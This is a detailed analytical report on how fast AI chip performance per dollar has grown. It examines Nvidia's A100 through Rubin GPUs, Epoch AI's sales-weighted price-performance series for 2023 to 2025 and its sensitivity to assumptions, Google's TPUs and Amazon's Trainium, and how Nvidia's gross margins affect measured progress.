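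The H100 is the only chip in the series whose design clearly improved 16-bit speed per transistor. The A100 delivered 5.8 TFLOPS of dense FP16 per billion transistors, and the H100 delivered 12.5. The figure has been about 12 ever since, including in Rubin. Nvidia has kept improving the arithmetic circuits, but the gains have been for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In Rubin, for instance, Nvidia doubled the work each tensor core does per clock cycle and raised the number of compute blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, from 160 to 224. If the doubling applied to 16-bit numbers, FP16 speed would have risen by a factor of 2.8 even at an unchanged clock speed, but it rose by a factor of 1.6.

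The B200's gain at FP16 came mostly from adding a second silicon die. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at once, called the reticle limit, and Nvidia's largest dies have been close to it since at least 2017. The V100 measured 815 mm², the A100 826 and the H100 814. For Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies of that size with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. Programs treat the pair as a single GPU. Earlier Nvidia products such as the K80 also had two dies on one board, but the connection between them was much slower.

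The B200's progress looks modest per die, with each die reaching 1,250 TFLOPS at dense FP16, 25% more than the H100 two years earlier. Each Blackwell streaming multiprocessor does twice as many FP16 operations per clock cycle as a Hopper one (Tirumala and Wong), but a full Blackwell die has 80 of them and a full Hopper die has 144. At the same clock speed, a full Blackwell die therefore does only about 11% more FP16 operations per second.

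The headline figure for Blackwell was 20,000 TFLOPS at sparse FP4, five times the H100's 4,000 at sparse FP8. Using two dies instead of one accounts for a factor of 2, the narrower number format for another factor of 2, and faster dies for the remaining factor of 1.25.

A second die adds to manufacturing costs, so it should raise performance per dollar only slightly unless the seller absorbs the cost. Nvidia seems to have absorbed much of it. Adjusted for inflation, buyers paid about $18 per square millimeter of silicon for the A100, $40 for the H100 and $24 for the B200, even though the B200 also has more than twice the H100's memory. Part of the B200's gain in performance per dollar therefore comes from the H100's high price, which Nvidia's profit margin likely helps explain.

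### Why the B300 is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8

The B200's dense throughput doubles from 5,000 TFLOPS at FP8 to 10,000 at FP4, as is usual when the number of bits halves. The B300 also delivers 5,000 at FP8, but 15,000 at FP4.

Blackwell Ultra has the same number of transistors as the B200, and TSMC makes both on the same process, so Nvidia had to sacrifice other performance to speed up FP4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that it sacrificed 8-bit integer and 64-bit floating-point performance. On Nvidia's eight-GPU boards, 8-bit integer performance fell from 72,000 trillion operations a second to 3,000 trillion, and 64-bit floating-point performance fell from 296 TFLOPS to 10. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* likewise suggests that Nvidia removed higher-precision units to make room for more FP4 units. The trade was sensible for companies that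 run AI models but bad for weather forecasters and other scientists who need 64-bit precision.

The B300's speed on sparse FP4 data stayed at 20,000 TFLOPS, so sparsity now raises its FP4 speed by a third instead of doubling it as usual.

FP4 is more useful than one might expect of a four-bit format. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, and a further factor covers the whole table. Each number therefore takes up about 4.5 bits, so Nvidia claims that NVFP4 needs roughly 3.5 times less memory than FP16, rather than 4 times less. Nvidia says NVFP4 is often less than 1% less accurate than FP8. In Tirumala and Wong's tests, the company's largest Nemotron-4 language model scored 81.1 on a test of general knowledge at both 16 bits and 4. These results are Nvidia's own and cover running a finished model. Training a model at 4 bits is harder because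 small errors can accumulate over many steps.

### The starting-point problem

Epoch AI's values make it easy to see how much the measured growth depends on the first chip in the comparison. With the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1, they are:

| Chip | Quarter | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Late 2023 | 0.65 |
| H100 | Late 2023 | 0.82 |
| GB200 | Late 2025 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | Late 2025 | 2.33 |

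The annual growth rate up to the GB300 depends on which earlier GPU is the starting point. The GB300 began shipping two and a half years after the H100, and the rise from 0.82 to 2.33 between them is 52% a year, which looks like a clear acceleration from the pre-boom rate. Measured from the A100, which came five years before the GB300, the rise from 0.65 to 2.33 is only 29% a year.

The difference comes from the H100's price. The H100 had 3.2 times the A100's TPP but cost 2.5 times as much before adjusting for inflation, so its buyers gained little per dollar. Measuring from the H100 therefore makes a return to ordinary value look like rapid progress. Epoch AI's average of 49% a year for all AI chips has the same problem, because it begins in 2023, when most spending went to the H100.

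The 29% growth rate is too low for a comparison of chips at launch, because it adjusts the A100's price only for inflation since 2023. Epoch AI uses a single dollar price for the A100, based on what buyers paid when it began shipping in volume, and converts spending to 2025 dollars using consumer prices in the quarter of each sale. Its series begins in 2023. This method is reasonable for measuring what buyers spent in 2023, but a comparison at launch should adjust the price from 2020. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth between mid-2020 and late 2023, so the correction lowers the A100's value from 0.65 to about 0.54 and raises the five-year growth rate to 34%.

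Epoch AI's older, server-based comparison does adjust each GPU's price from its release date, but with a producer price index. If that index rose more slowly than consumer prices after 2020, the correction would be smaller, and the rate would fall between 29% and 34%.

The A100's price is also uncertain. If early buyers paid $15,000 rather than $12,000, price-performance grew about 40% a year from the A100 to the GB300. If they paid $10,000, it grew about 29% a year. These rates are all below 52%, and the highest is only modestly above the pre-boom estimates.

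If the H100 had launched at about $22,000, price-performance would have improved at a steady 34% a year from the A100 to the GB300. The same chips would then have shown no acceleration after 2022. The H100's performance per dollar also rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 in late 2025, although its specifications stayed the same. A lower price and general inflation account for the entire gain.

### Which designs the boom could have shaped

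Nvidia doesn't publish when it starts designing a chip, but there are some clues for Rubin. *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that Nvidia had finished the design and sent it to TSMC for production. Volume shipments followed about a year later. Tirumala and Wong's 2024 roadmap had already shown Rubin with eight stacks of HBM4 memory and a link speed of 3,600 gigabytes a second, and the finished chip has both. Nvidia had therefore settled important parts of the design at least two years before the chip shipped in volume.

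If the main design work began a year or two before that roadmap, the total lead time is three to four years. Applying this estimate to the other new architectures gives the following dates.

| Architecture | Volume shipments | Likely start of design |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | mid-2020 | 2016–2017 |
| Hopper (H100) | late 2022 | 2018–2019 |
| Blackwell (B200) | late 2024 | 2020–2021 |
| Rubin | August–October 2026 | 2022–2023 |

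By this reckoning, the B200 came mostly from research done before the boom. If its designers also finished about a year before volume shipments, they could have benefited from extra money only in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when Nvidia's research spending rose by just 19%. FP16 performance per dollar grew faster from the H100 to the B200 than in any other step in the series, but added research can explain little of that growth. The boom may still have affected the B200's price and how quickly Nvidia could bring it into production.

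The B300 could have benefited more. Changing the mix of arithmetic units takes less time than creating a new architecture, and Nvidia could have decided on it after seeing how many people were using chatbots. But the change favored one number format at the expense of others.

Rubin is probably the first complete architecture that engineers designed mainly during the boom. It began shipping only in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Rubin came about 15 months after the B300 and is 1.6 times as fast at FP16, 3.5 times as fast at FP8 and 2.3 times as fast at FP4. The FP16 gain almost exactly matches the increase in transistors, which came mainly from TSMC's newer process. The larger gains at FP8 and FP4 are the most likely to have come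 from Nvidia's added research. How much buyers benefit from them depends on Rubin's price, which is unavailable.

### Yearly releases

Nvidia now aims to release a new data-center GPU every year. Tirumala and Wong's roadmap, labeled "One-Year Rhythm", shows Hopper in 2022, an improved Hopper in 2023, Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. When Nvidia launched the Rubin platform in January 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, spoke of an "annual cadence" of new generations, according to IT-Online.

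Nvidia still releases a new architecture about every two years, as it mostly did before the boom. Del Sozzo and colleagues list new architectures in 2010, 2012, 2014, 2016, 2017, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. The products Nvidia has added in between are revisions. The H200 has the same arithmetic speeds as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and 43% more memory bandwidth. The B300 has the same FP16 and FP8 speeds as the B200. The yearly schedule has therefore not made dense FP16 speed grow faster.

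The revisions do help customers whose programs have to wait for data, in ways that peak FLOP/s doesn't measure. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and computes exponentials twice as fast. Calculating exponentials can slow language models down when they process long texts.

Nvidia also seems to be releasing new architectures a little faster. The gap between first volume shipments shrank from about 2.5 years (A100 to H100) to 2 (H100 to B200) and then to about 1.75 (B200 to Rubin). Three intervals are too few to establish a trend, especially since production problems can move a launch by several months. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the previous platform took. Faster adoption raises the average quality of the chips in use, even if each generation is no better than it would otherwise have been.

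### Nvidia's case for faster progress

Nvidia argues that peak arithmetic speed is the wrong measure. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company told chip engineers that output per watt, response time and reliability now matter more, because its customers earn money from the tokens, or short pieces of text, that their language models produce. Nvidia says that each token costs a tenth as much to produce on a Rubin rack as on a GB200 rack, and that training a large model on Rubin takes a quarter as many GPUs.

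Much of this argument is sound. Rubin has about 2.4 to 2.75 times the B300's memory bandwidth, depending on which of Nvidia's published figures is right, but only 1.6 times its FP16 throughput. Fast links connect 72 GPUs in the GB200 and later racks, compared with eight in a Hopper server, which helps when a model is too large for a few chips. A customer who pays by the token benefits from all these improvements.

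The claim about training is also plausible on the specifications alone, because Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at both FP8 and FP4. The tenfold saving per token is harder to assess. It applies to one model, with long inputs and fast responses, and Nvidia labels the performance figures behind it as subject to change. Such comparisons can also include gains from better software. In one of Nvidia's projections, the B300 uses FP4 and a newer way of dividing work among GPUs, while the H100 uses FP8 and an older method. H100 owners could get some of that gain by updating their software.

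Other headline numbers mix different specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* repeats Nvidia's claim that Rubin's 50,000 TFLOPS for running models is five times the GB200's speed. Rubin's figure assumes sparse data, while the GB200's 10,000 is its dense speed. The ratio is 2.5 if both figures are sparse and 3.5 if both are dense. However, Nvidia says Rubin can exploit sparsity in most models without retraining, which would make the sparse figure more realistic than on earlier chips.

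Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives an even larger number. A Rubin GPU at sparse FP4 is about 2,600 times as fast as the P100 of 2016, which reached 19 TFLOPS at FP16. The remaining factor of roughly 15,000 cannot come from the quoted speed of a single chip.

Nvidia's GPUs have outpaced Moore's law in speed, but not in transistor count or performance per dollar. In its familiar form, the law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows by 41% a year. From the A100 to Rubin, the transistor count grew by 34% a year per GPU and by only about 20% a year per die. Dense FP16 speed per GPU grew by 50% a year over the same period, and the growth in speed was far higher if narrower formats count. Up to the B300, TPP per dollar grew by 34% a year and dense FP16 speed per dollar by 23%.

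## The average AI chip bought from 2023 to 2025

Buyers purchase a mix of new chips, older chips and chips from Nvidia's competitors, so the average dollar can buy much more or less performance than a dollar spent on the newest GPU. Epoch AI estimates average performance per dollar for each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and a line fitted to the twelve estimates rises by 49% a year. That is faster than most estimates of the rate before the boom. But nearly all the growth comes from a single switch, from Nvidia's Hopper chips to Blackwell, and two reasonable changes to the assumptions would lower the rate to about 34%.

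### How Epoch AI calculates the average

The calculation covers 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six of Google's TPUs, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese company Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplies every chip's TPP by the number sold, adds up the results, and divides by total spending:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

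Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. If they spend $90 on a chip with a performance per dollar of 1 and $10 on a chip with a performance per dollar of 4, the average is 1.3.

Few of these companies publish unit sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's by splitting the company's reported AI computing revenue among its chips, using comments from earnings calls, and dividing by an estimated price. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the TPUs and Trainium2 look cheaper. All spending is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the fitted growth rate is 45%.

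### Two quarters compared

The table shows the first and last quarters of the series. Spending is in billions of 2025 dollars, and performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The bottom row is calculated from the others.

| Chip | Spending, early 2023 | Performance per dollar, early 2023 | Spending, late 2025 | Performance per dollar, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | – | – |
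| H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | – | – | 15.51 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | – | – | 32.03 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | – | – | 1.34 | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | – | – | 1.63 | 5.88 |
| Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 9.00 | 2.42 |
| All chips | 3.78 | 0.92 | 60.12 | 2.32 |

AI chip buyers got, on average, 2.5 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as in early 2023. They also spent 16 times as much each quarter, which accounts for most of the roughly 40-fold increase in the computing power they bought.

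No chip became faster while it was on sale. If buyers in late 2025 had divided their money among the same chips as in early 2023, the average would have been about 1.05, or 15% higher than at the start. General inflation accounts for roughly half of that gain, because Epoch AI treats most chips' dollar prices as fixed, which makes them slightly cheaper in constant dollars every quarter. The H100's falling price accounts for the rest. Buyers switching to other chips raised the average by a further factor of 2.2.

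Most of that switching was to better technology, since the GB300 delivers more per dollar than the H100. But the average rises when buyers adopt a new chip, which can be years after engineers designed it. Replacing H100s at 0.90 with GB300s at 2.33 raises the average 2.6-fold, however long it takes. Measured growth is 89% a year if the replacement takes a year and a half, and 37% if it takes three years. A boom that helps a manufacturer increase production quickly can therefore raise the measured rate even if it has no effect on chip design.

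The average also changes when spending shifts between chip companies. In late 2025, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance, partly because their prices exclude a profit margin like Nvidia's.

### One change of generation

Epoch AI finds that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

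The H100 and H200 accounted for 86% of spending in late 2023 and still made up 71% in the third quarter of 2024. Because buyers were mostly ordering the same chips, the average could not rise much. Blackwell's share then grew from 20% in late 2024 to 47% in the following quarter and 79% in late 2025. By then the switch to Blackwell was nearly over, and the average rose by only about 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

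US export rules contributed to the flat period. From early 2024, Nvidia sold the H20 in China, a chip it had weakened to comply with those rules. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for up to 11% of quarterly spending. Without it, average price-performance would have grown by about 12% a year instead of 5% between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024.

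The twelve quarters thus include one full change of generation and the end of another, since the A100 still accounted for a fifth of spending in early 2023. Hopper chips also rose quickly, from their first sales in the third quarter of 2022 to more than half of Nvidia's AI chip sales two quarters later, according to sales data Epoch AI published in January 2026. But much of that rise came after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show how quickly buyers adopted new generations before the boom.

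### How the growth rate changes with the assumptions

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year for the fitted rate, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It calculates the interval by refitting the line many times to random samples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. The interval shows how much the result depends on particular quarters, but not how different another generation of chips might have been, because every sample comes from the same period.

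Other calculations from the same table give a wider range.

| Calculation | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's fitted line | 49% |
| First and last quarters only | 40% |
| Second quarter of 2023 and last quarter only | 48% |
| Line fitted to 2023 and 2024 | 19% |
| Line fitted to 2024 and 2025 | 83% |
| Full line, H100 at $25,000 throughout | 42% |
| Full line, GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 40% |
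| Full line, H100 at $25,000 and GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 34% |
| Full line, Blackwell prices 15% lower | 57% |

The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar over 2.75 years, which gives the 40% a year in the second row. This is close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 on Nvidia's chips since 2007, though their figure is not adjusted for inflation. The fitted line is steeper because the average stayed low for a year and a half and then rose quickly. But a rate calculated from two endpoints is also sensitive to the choice of endpoints. The average fell by about 6% in the second quarter of 2023, as Nvidia's sales grew and other chips' share shrank, so starting from that quarter raises the rate to 48%.

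The H100's price matters because the chip dominated the early quarters. Epoch AI estimates that the price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, whereas its January 2026 data used $25,000 throughout. Two sources support the lower figure. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had sold four million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about $24,000 in May 2023. But Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which suggests an average closer to $30,000, and buyers may have paid more during the 2023 shortage. If the higher price is right, part of the later growth in price-performance came from prices falling as the shortage eased.

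The GB300's speed matters to the fitted rate because the chip accounted for more than half of spending in late 2025. At FP8, its TPP drops from 60,000 to the GB200's 40,000, so only customers who run models at 4 bits get the full benefit of the newer chip. Using the lower figure cuts the fitted rate to 40%. Also holding the H100's price constant at $25,000 lowers it to 34%, almost the same as the 33% that Epoch AI measured for GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

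The fitted rate could also be too low. Huang's figures imply that Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. If the gap arose only because Epoch AI overestimated Blackwell prices, the true prices would be about 15% lower and the fitted rate would be 57%. Epoch AI also suggests other explanations, such as sales of cheaper, less powerful Blackwell models, which would raise the rate by less.

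The uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip prices is enough by itself to change the estimated growth in price-performance. Its ranges are $27,000 to $35,000 for the H100 in 2023, $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. Combining the lowest early price with the highest later prices gives growth of 33% a year between the first and last quarters, while combining the highest early price with the lowest later prices gives 48%. Prices for some other chips are even less certain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a range of $10,000 to $20,000 for AMD's MI325X, but that chip accounted for too little of total spending to affect the trend much.

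### No matching series from before the boom

The main limit is that the series starts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, because Epoch AI has little sales data from before then. The series can show how fast price-performance grew during the boom, but it has no pre-boom rate for comparison. Older studies used other chips and formats, and they mostly weighted every model equally, regardless of sales. Even so, their results overlap with Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66%. That interval includes the 36% growth that Pilz and colleagues found for 16-bit supercomputers, and it starts where the interval for GPUs from 2006 to 2021 ends.

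Nvidia's sales data go back a little further, to early 2022, when all the AI chips that Epoch AI counts for the company were A100s. From then to late 2025, the average performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips rose by about 36% a year before adjusting for inflation. Measured from early 2023, it rose by about 43% a year. The extra year lowers the rate because the H100 cost so much that early buyers got little more performance per dollar by switching to it. One extra year, in which Nvidia sold mostly A100s, is too short to establish a pre-boom trend.

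Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's 2016 data-center GPU. It has about 200 times the performance and costs 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars. The improvement in performance per dollar also works out to 49% a year over roughly nine years. The gain from the A100's launch in 2020 to the GB300 was about 4.3-fold, or 34% a year, which leaves about 8.6-fold, or roughly 70% a year, for the four years from the P100 to the A100.

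On this measure, Nvidia's price-performance improved faster before 2020 than afterwards. Much of the earlier gain came from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary progress has slowed. But it does make 49% look much less exceptional.

### Peak speed and time of sale

The series uses peak speeds, which can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which perform long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Because both figures cover the same hardware, and therefore the same spending, performance per dollar for agents rose about 1.8-fold relative to peak performance per dollar. A company that mainly runs agents may have gained more from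 new chips than the 49% suggests.

Using one price for most chips also hides discounts and markups. The GB200's value rises from 1.72 to 1.76 over a year only because of inflation. The series would not show any gain from Nvidia cutting the price during that time, or any loss from buyers paying extra. It also treats the H200 as an H100, although it has more memory and probably costs more.

The series counts chips when companies sell them, and customers may take months to install them. Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI estimates sales in each calendar quarter by assuming that sales were steady within each financial quarter. Installation delays and sales assigned to the wrong quarter could shift the Blackwell surge by a few months, but they are unlikely to change its size much. Most estimates of unit sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90%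 intervals that span a factor of about two.

### What newer data could change

Epoch AI ended the series in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Its list of new publications, *Our latest work*, included no update to the series in early December 2026. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026, so the growth rate could fall when Epoch AI adds the first half of that year. If average price-performance had stayed at its late-2025 level through the second quarter of 2026, growth since early 2023 would be 33% a year rather than 40%.

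However, custom chips may have pushed the average up. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the total computing power shipped doubled. But Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI plans to include the prices those customers pay. This would make TPUs look more expensive than in the current series, even if Google still paid the same for them.

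An independent price index that adjusts for quality would be a useful check, but there seems to be none for AI chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its producer price index for changes in the quality of desktop processors. It estimates how price depends on features such as the number of cores, clock speed and power use, which lets it separate price changes from product improvements. A similar index for AI chips could value memory and bandwidth separately instead of measuring quality by TPP alone.

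Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduces a simpler index of asking prices for servers with eight Nvidia GPUs. It tracks new B300 servers and both new and refurbished H100 servers, without adjusting for quality. The index could show price changes that Epoch AI's fixed prices don't reflect, and help test the estimate that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. But asking prices for whole servers may differ greatly from what the largest buyers pay for chips.

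## Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium: technology or profit margin?

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Trainium, and pay far less per chip than Nvidia's customers pay for a GPU. On Epoch AI's scale of performance per dollar, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Nvidia's newer GB300 scores 2.33. Most of this difference comes from profit margins. Performance per dollar has grown from one TPU generation to the next about as fast as it did for GPUs before the boom, though the price estimates are too rough to rule out an acceleration.

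### TPUs since 2022

Google buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. The price is secret, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates each chip's production cost from its parts and adds Broadcom's gross margin, which is probably about 60%. The table uses these estimated prices. The speeds for v4 to v6e come from Google's specifications, and Trainium2's speed is calculated from its score on Epoch AI's scale.

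| Chip | Available | Peak speed, TFLOPS | TPP | Price to Google or Amazon | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | May 2022 | 275 (16-bit) | 4,400 | $3,400 | 1.3 |
| TPU v5e | August 2023 | 197 (16-bit) | 3,200 | $2,700 | 1.2 |
| TPU v5p | December 2023 | 459 (16-bit) | 7,300 | $6,000 | 1.2 |
| TPU v6e | October 2024 | 918 (16-bit) | 14,700 | $4,100 | 3.6 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | 4,614 (FP8) | 36,900 | $12,000 | 3.1 |
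| TPU 8t | planned for late 2026 | 12,600 (FP4) | 50,400 | unknown | – |
| TPU 8i | planned for late 2026 | 10,100 (FP4) | 40,400 | unknown | – |
| Trainium2 | late 2024 | 667 (16-bit) | 10,700 | about $4,000 | 2.7 |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2,517 (FP8) | 20,100 | unknown | – |

From v4 to Ironwood, TPP per dollar rose 2.4-fold in three and a half years. That is 28% a year, or about 32% after adjusting for inflation. The adjusted rate is close to the 33% for GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and the 34% for Nvidia's chips from the A100 to the B300. But Epoch AI gives a range of $2,700 to $4,500 for v4 and $9,800 to $14,700 for Ironwood, so the rate before adjusting for inflation could be from 13% to 47%.

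Google's chips improved faster than Nvidia's on 16-bit work. Ironwood processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so its gain over v4 is the same whether measured in dense 16-bit performance or TPP. Nvidia's inflation-adjusted gain at dense FP16 was only 23% a year.

The growth rate depends on the starting chip, as it did for Nvidia. Neither v5 chip was better value than v4 at these prices, so growth from the v5p to Ironwood comes to 62% a year. v4 was also probably in use well before May 2022, the starting date used here, because SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, says Google used to announce a TPU only when it was already deploying the next one. Moving that date back a year lowers the annual growth rate from v4 from 28% to 21%.

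The whole gain came from the v6e. Its designers enlarged the grid of multiplying units from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256, which quadrupled the operations per clock cycle. Google says the chip's peak speed is 4.7 times its predecessor's, while the price rose by only half. Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the v6e's 32. At about $15 a gigabyte, the extra memory accounts for roughly $2,400 of the $3,300 difference in production cost. Ironwood therefore does less arithmetic per dollar than the v6e, although it may be the better buy for large models.

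If Google takes as long as Nvidia to design a chip, about three to four years, work on the v6e began in 2020 or 2021, before the boom. The eighth generation would be the first designed mainly during it. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, claim that the 8t, a training chip, delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar. The 8t's FP4 speed is also 2.7 times Ironwood's FP8 speed, so the switch to 4-bit numbers could account for the entire gain if the price stayed the same. TPP rose by a factor of only 1.4. For the 8i, which runs finished models, the claimed gain is up to 80%, and TPP rose by 9%.

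The cost of making the new chips is hard to estimate from outside Google because press reports disagree about the manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that TSMC makes them on its 3-nanometer N3 process, while heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports the newer and more expensive 2-nanometer process.

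### Trainium

Amazon's chips have a shorter record. Epoch AI has a cost only for Trainium2, which SemiAnalysis puts at about $4,000. The first Trainium was about 30% as fast as Trainium2, but there is no price for it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, says Trainium3 is twice as fast as Trainium2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. AWS gives the chip's speed for dense 8-bit numbers, so the doubling may not apply to 16-bit work. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises 4.4 times the computing performance, but that figure is for whole servers, and about half of the improvement comes from putting more chips in each one.

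Trainium3 would have to cost less than about $7,500 to beat Trainium2 on TPP per dollar, and less than about $5,700 to keep up a 33% yearly gain. It has 144 gigabytes of memory, 1.5 times as much as Trainium2, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The extra memory alone would add about $700 to the chip's cost.

AWS plans to introduce Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), AWS has raised its target from six to ten times Trainium3's FP4 speed and aims to double energy efficiency. If both targets refer to the same work, the chip will draw about five times as much power as Trainium3. It will then probably be much larger and more expensive, so performance per dollar would rise far less than tenfold.

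### Two kinds of price on one scale

The GB300 has about four times the TPP of the v6e but costs ten times as much. The GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the $4,100 Google pays Broadcom for a v6e excludes even the salaries of Google's own chip designers.

Gross margin links a chip's price to its production cost:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is roughly 75%, so its prices are about four times its costs. A simple correction would multiply the v6e's price by four, lowering its score from 5.88 to about 1.5, well below the GB300's.

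However, this correction counts two margins, because the $4,100 already includes Broadcom's. Epoch AI estimates that the v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to produce. A company that made it at that cost and sold it at a 75% margin would charge $6,400 to $7,600, which gives a score between 3.2 and 3.8. The lower score of 1.5 would be right only if Google resold the chip for $16,400, adding a 75% margin on top of Broadcom's.

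### What the chips cost to make

Comparing production costs avoids having to choose a profit margin. The best estimate of an Nvidia chip's production cost is in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

The calculation adds up the costs of the parts. A silicon wafer costs about $17,000 and has room for roughly 65 dies of the B200's size. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, and a B200 needs two. Its 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $2,900. Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one unit, costs about $1,100. The rest of the cost comes from power circuits, circuit boards, testing, and the dies and memory lost when a finished package fails.

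Several of these inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of dies work and 65% to 95% of packages do. Its estimate of the total ranges from $5,700 to $7,300.

No comparable estimate exists for the GB300, but the B200's cost plus the cost of 96 more gigabytes of memory and the 25–40% packaging premium that Epoch AI assumes for Blackwell Ultra comes to about $8,200. For the TPUs, the table uses the middle of Epoch AI's cost ranges.

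| Chip | Purchase price | Production cost | TPP per dollar of price | TPP per dollar of production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | $1,750 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $12,000 | $5,050 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | $6,400 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| GB300 | $42,000 | about $8,200 | 1.4 | 7.3 |

Ironwood offers almost three times the GB200's performance per dollar of purchase price, but only about 20% more per dollar of production cost, where it ties with the GB300. The v6e's lead over the GB300 likewise shrinks from 2.5 times to about 1.15 times. Margins therefore explain most of the custom chips' apparent advantage. However, the GB300's result depends on its unusually fast FP4 circuits. At FP8, it would score 4.9 in the last column, a third below Ironwood.

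Google's savings also look smaller once electricity, buildings and other running costs are included. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's claim that an Ironwood chip costs the company about 44% less to own and run than a GB200. Since the two chips have similar FP8 speeds, that works out to about 1.65 times as much computing per dollar for Ironwood.

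### How margins can hide progress

A high margin makes a chip worse value, but it doesn't by itself slow the growth of price-performance. Only a change in the margin affects growth, as the formula shows when rearranged:

performance per dollar of price = performance per dollar of production cost × (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia's gross margin was about 65% in fiscal 2022 and 57% in fiscal 2023. It rose to 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024, according to NVIDIA (2025), and was 74.8% two years later, Tom's Hardware reports. Price was therefore 2.9 times production cost in fiscal 2022, 2.3 times in fiscal 2023, and 4 times at the later margin of about 75%. That is an increase by a factor of 1.4 from fiscal 2022, or 1.7 from fiscal 2023. The comparison with fiscal 2022 is fairer because Nvidia wrote down excess inventory in fiscal 2023, which temporarily lowered its margin.

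An increase of this size can hide a lot of technical progress. If performance per dollar of production cost doubled while the price-to-cost ratio rose by a factor of 1.4, buyers would get only 43% more performance per dollar. If the same increase had applied to Nvidia's data-center GPUs between the A100 and the B300, TPP per dollar would have grown about 43% a year without the higher margin, instead of 34%. With the factor of 1.7, it would have grown 49% a year. Both rates would be well above the rate for GPUs before the boom.

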